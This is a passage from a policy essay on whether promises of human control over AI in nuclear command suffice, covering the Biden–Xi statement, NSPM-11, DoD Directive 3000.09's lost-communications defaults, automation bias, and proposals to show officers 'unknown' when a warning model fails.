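The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A warning model could repeatedly give false reports without violating it, provided a person decided what to do about them. The American wording also covers what informs the president, which plainly includes a missile warning. Even so, Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning data. Section 1638 comes closest to covering the link detector, since a model that wrongly rejected genuine orders would interfere with their validation. But it is a statement of policy that uses "should",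 and it sets no test an engineer could apply.

These texts require a person to be present, but none specifies what a component that supplies information to that person should do when it fails. The person could see "no attack", "unknown" or a blank screen. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), published days before Biden and Xi met, made the related criticism that the main efforts to reduce the risks of military AI did not adequately address decision-support systems.

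The promises are also easy to change. In June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on AI in national security. It rescinded Biden's October 2024 memorandum on the same subject and ordered new policy on how agencies govern their AI, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from nuclear decisions. That ban now depends on NSPM-11 and the policies that officials write under it. The 2025 law is more durable because a president cannot repeal it alone.

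### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has written a fail-safe default for lost communications, but for a different kind of system. Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select or engage targets with some independence. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only targets that an operator has chosen. The directive's first version, from 2012, required designers to ensure that those on uncrewed platforms would not pick new targets by themselves if communications degraded or failed.

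The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has no separate rule of this kind, but other provisions keep part of the old default. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits it to targets an operator has selected, with or without a radio link. The directive also requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. If the link is down, it cannot get that input and must end the engagement.

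This default is narrower than the rule for a bomber without a go-order. A fully autonomous weapon that loses contact may keep selecting and attacking targets within its limits, and must stop or ask for operator input only if it leaves them.

The directive counts degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure. It defines minimising failure as reducing *unintended engagements* to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". The Pentagon thus faces a version of the always/never requirement here too, and settles it by giving priority to avoiding unintended engagements while accepting some risk of them.

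The directive would not cover a missile-warning model, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. If it did, its monitoring provision would be useful. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use that could cause failures. This is in effect a requirement to watch for distribution shift, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

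The 2023 directive may already be out of date. NSPM-11 gave the secretary of defense 90 days from June 5, 2026, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The deadline was September 3, but a news search found no reissued text, so it is uncertain whether the Pentagon has changed the provisions on failure. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary a week after the order to ask how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

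### Whether human control is enough

There is a good case for governments promising human control. In both formulas, H is joined to the other conditions by "and", so if the crew or the leader refuses, nothing launches, whatever errors the upstream components have made. People have refused, as Petrov did in 1983 and the staff of about thirty Soviet command centres did in the 1970s. The promise also doesn't depend on the technology, so it will not need rewriting for each new kind of model. A public rule on how components fail, by contrast, could show an enemy which faults to cause.

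Most analysts also oppose automating the launch decision, the step that the promises cover. The NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls the use of AI for automated retaliatory launch highly risky and advises against it. Lin writes that no serious proposal has emerged to let a computer make the launch decision. Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 proposal is at least a partial exception, because the president would decide only in advance.

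The case's weakness is that H is not independent of the other inputs. Lin describes a chain that begins with AI processing all the sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The chain satisfies the promises because a human makes the decision, but the leader has no other information to base it on. People also often defer to a computer's conclusion, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes Shanahan's warning that AI which merges many sources "may create false confidence" in what leaders think they know.

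Without information independent of the warning system, a leader can be much more likely to launch by mistake, even with full control of the decision. Suppose the system wrongly recommends a launch once every ten years. A leader with independent information who rejects 99 percent of these recommendations would launch by mistake once in 1,000 years on average. A leader who sees only the system's output and rejects half would do so once in 20 years.

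Human control can also stop a response to a false alarm, but a leader cannot respond to an attack that a model has missed. A missed attack matters less to a country with submarines at sea than to one that depends on bombers or silo-based missiles.

For these reasons, War on the Rocks argues that keeping AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly predicts that governments will keep the launch decision in human hands, but argues that AI is still making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, partly through miscalculation. Promises of human control address the risk of a machine launching by itself, but offer much less protection against a person launching because of what a machine reported.

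The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. For warning models, a government could promise to show officers "unknown" when a failure is detected and to always let them see each sensor's own report. Neither promise would reveal how to deceive the model. Lin doubts that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command could be verified, even with intrusive inspections, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running. A government could still adopt both measures by itself, since without them its own officers would see a blank screen when the model failed.
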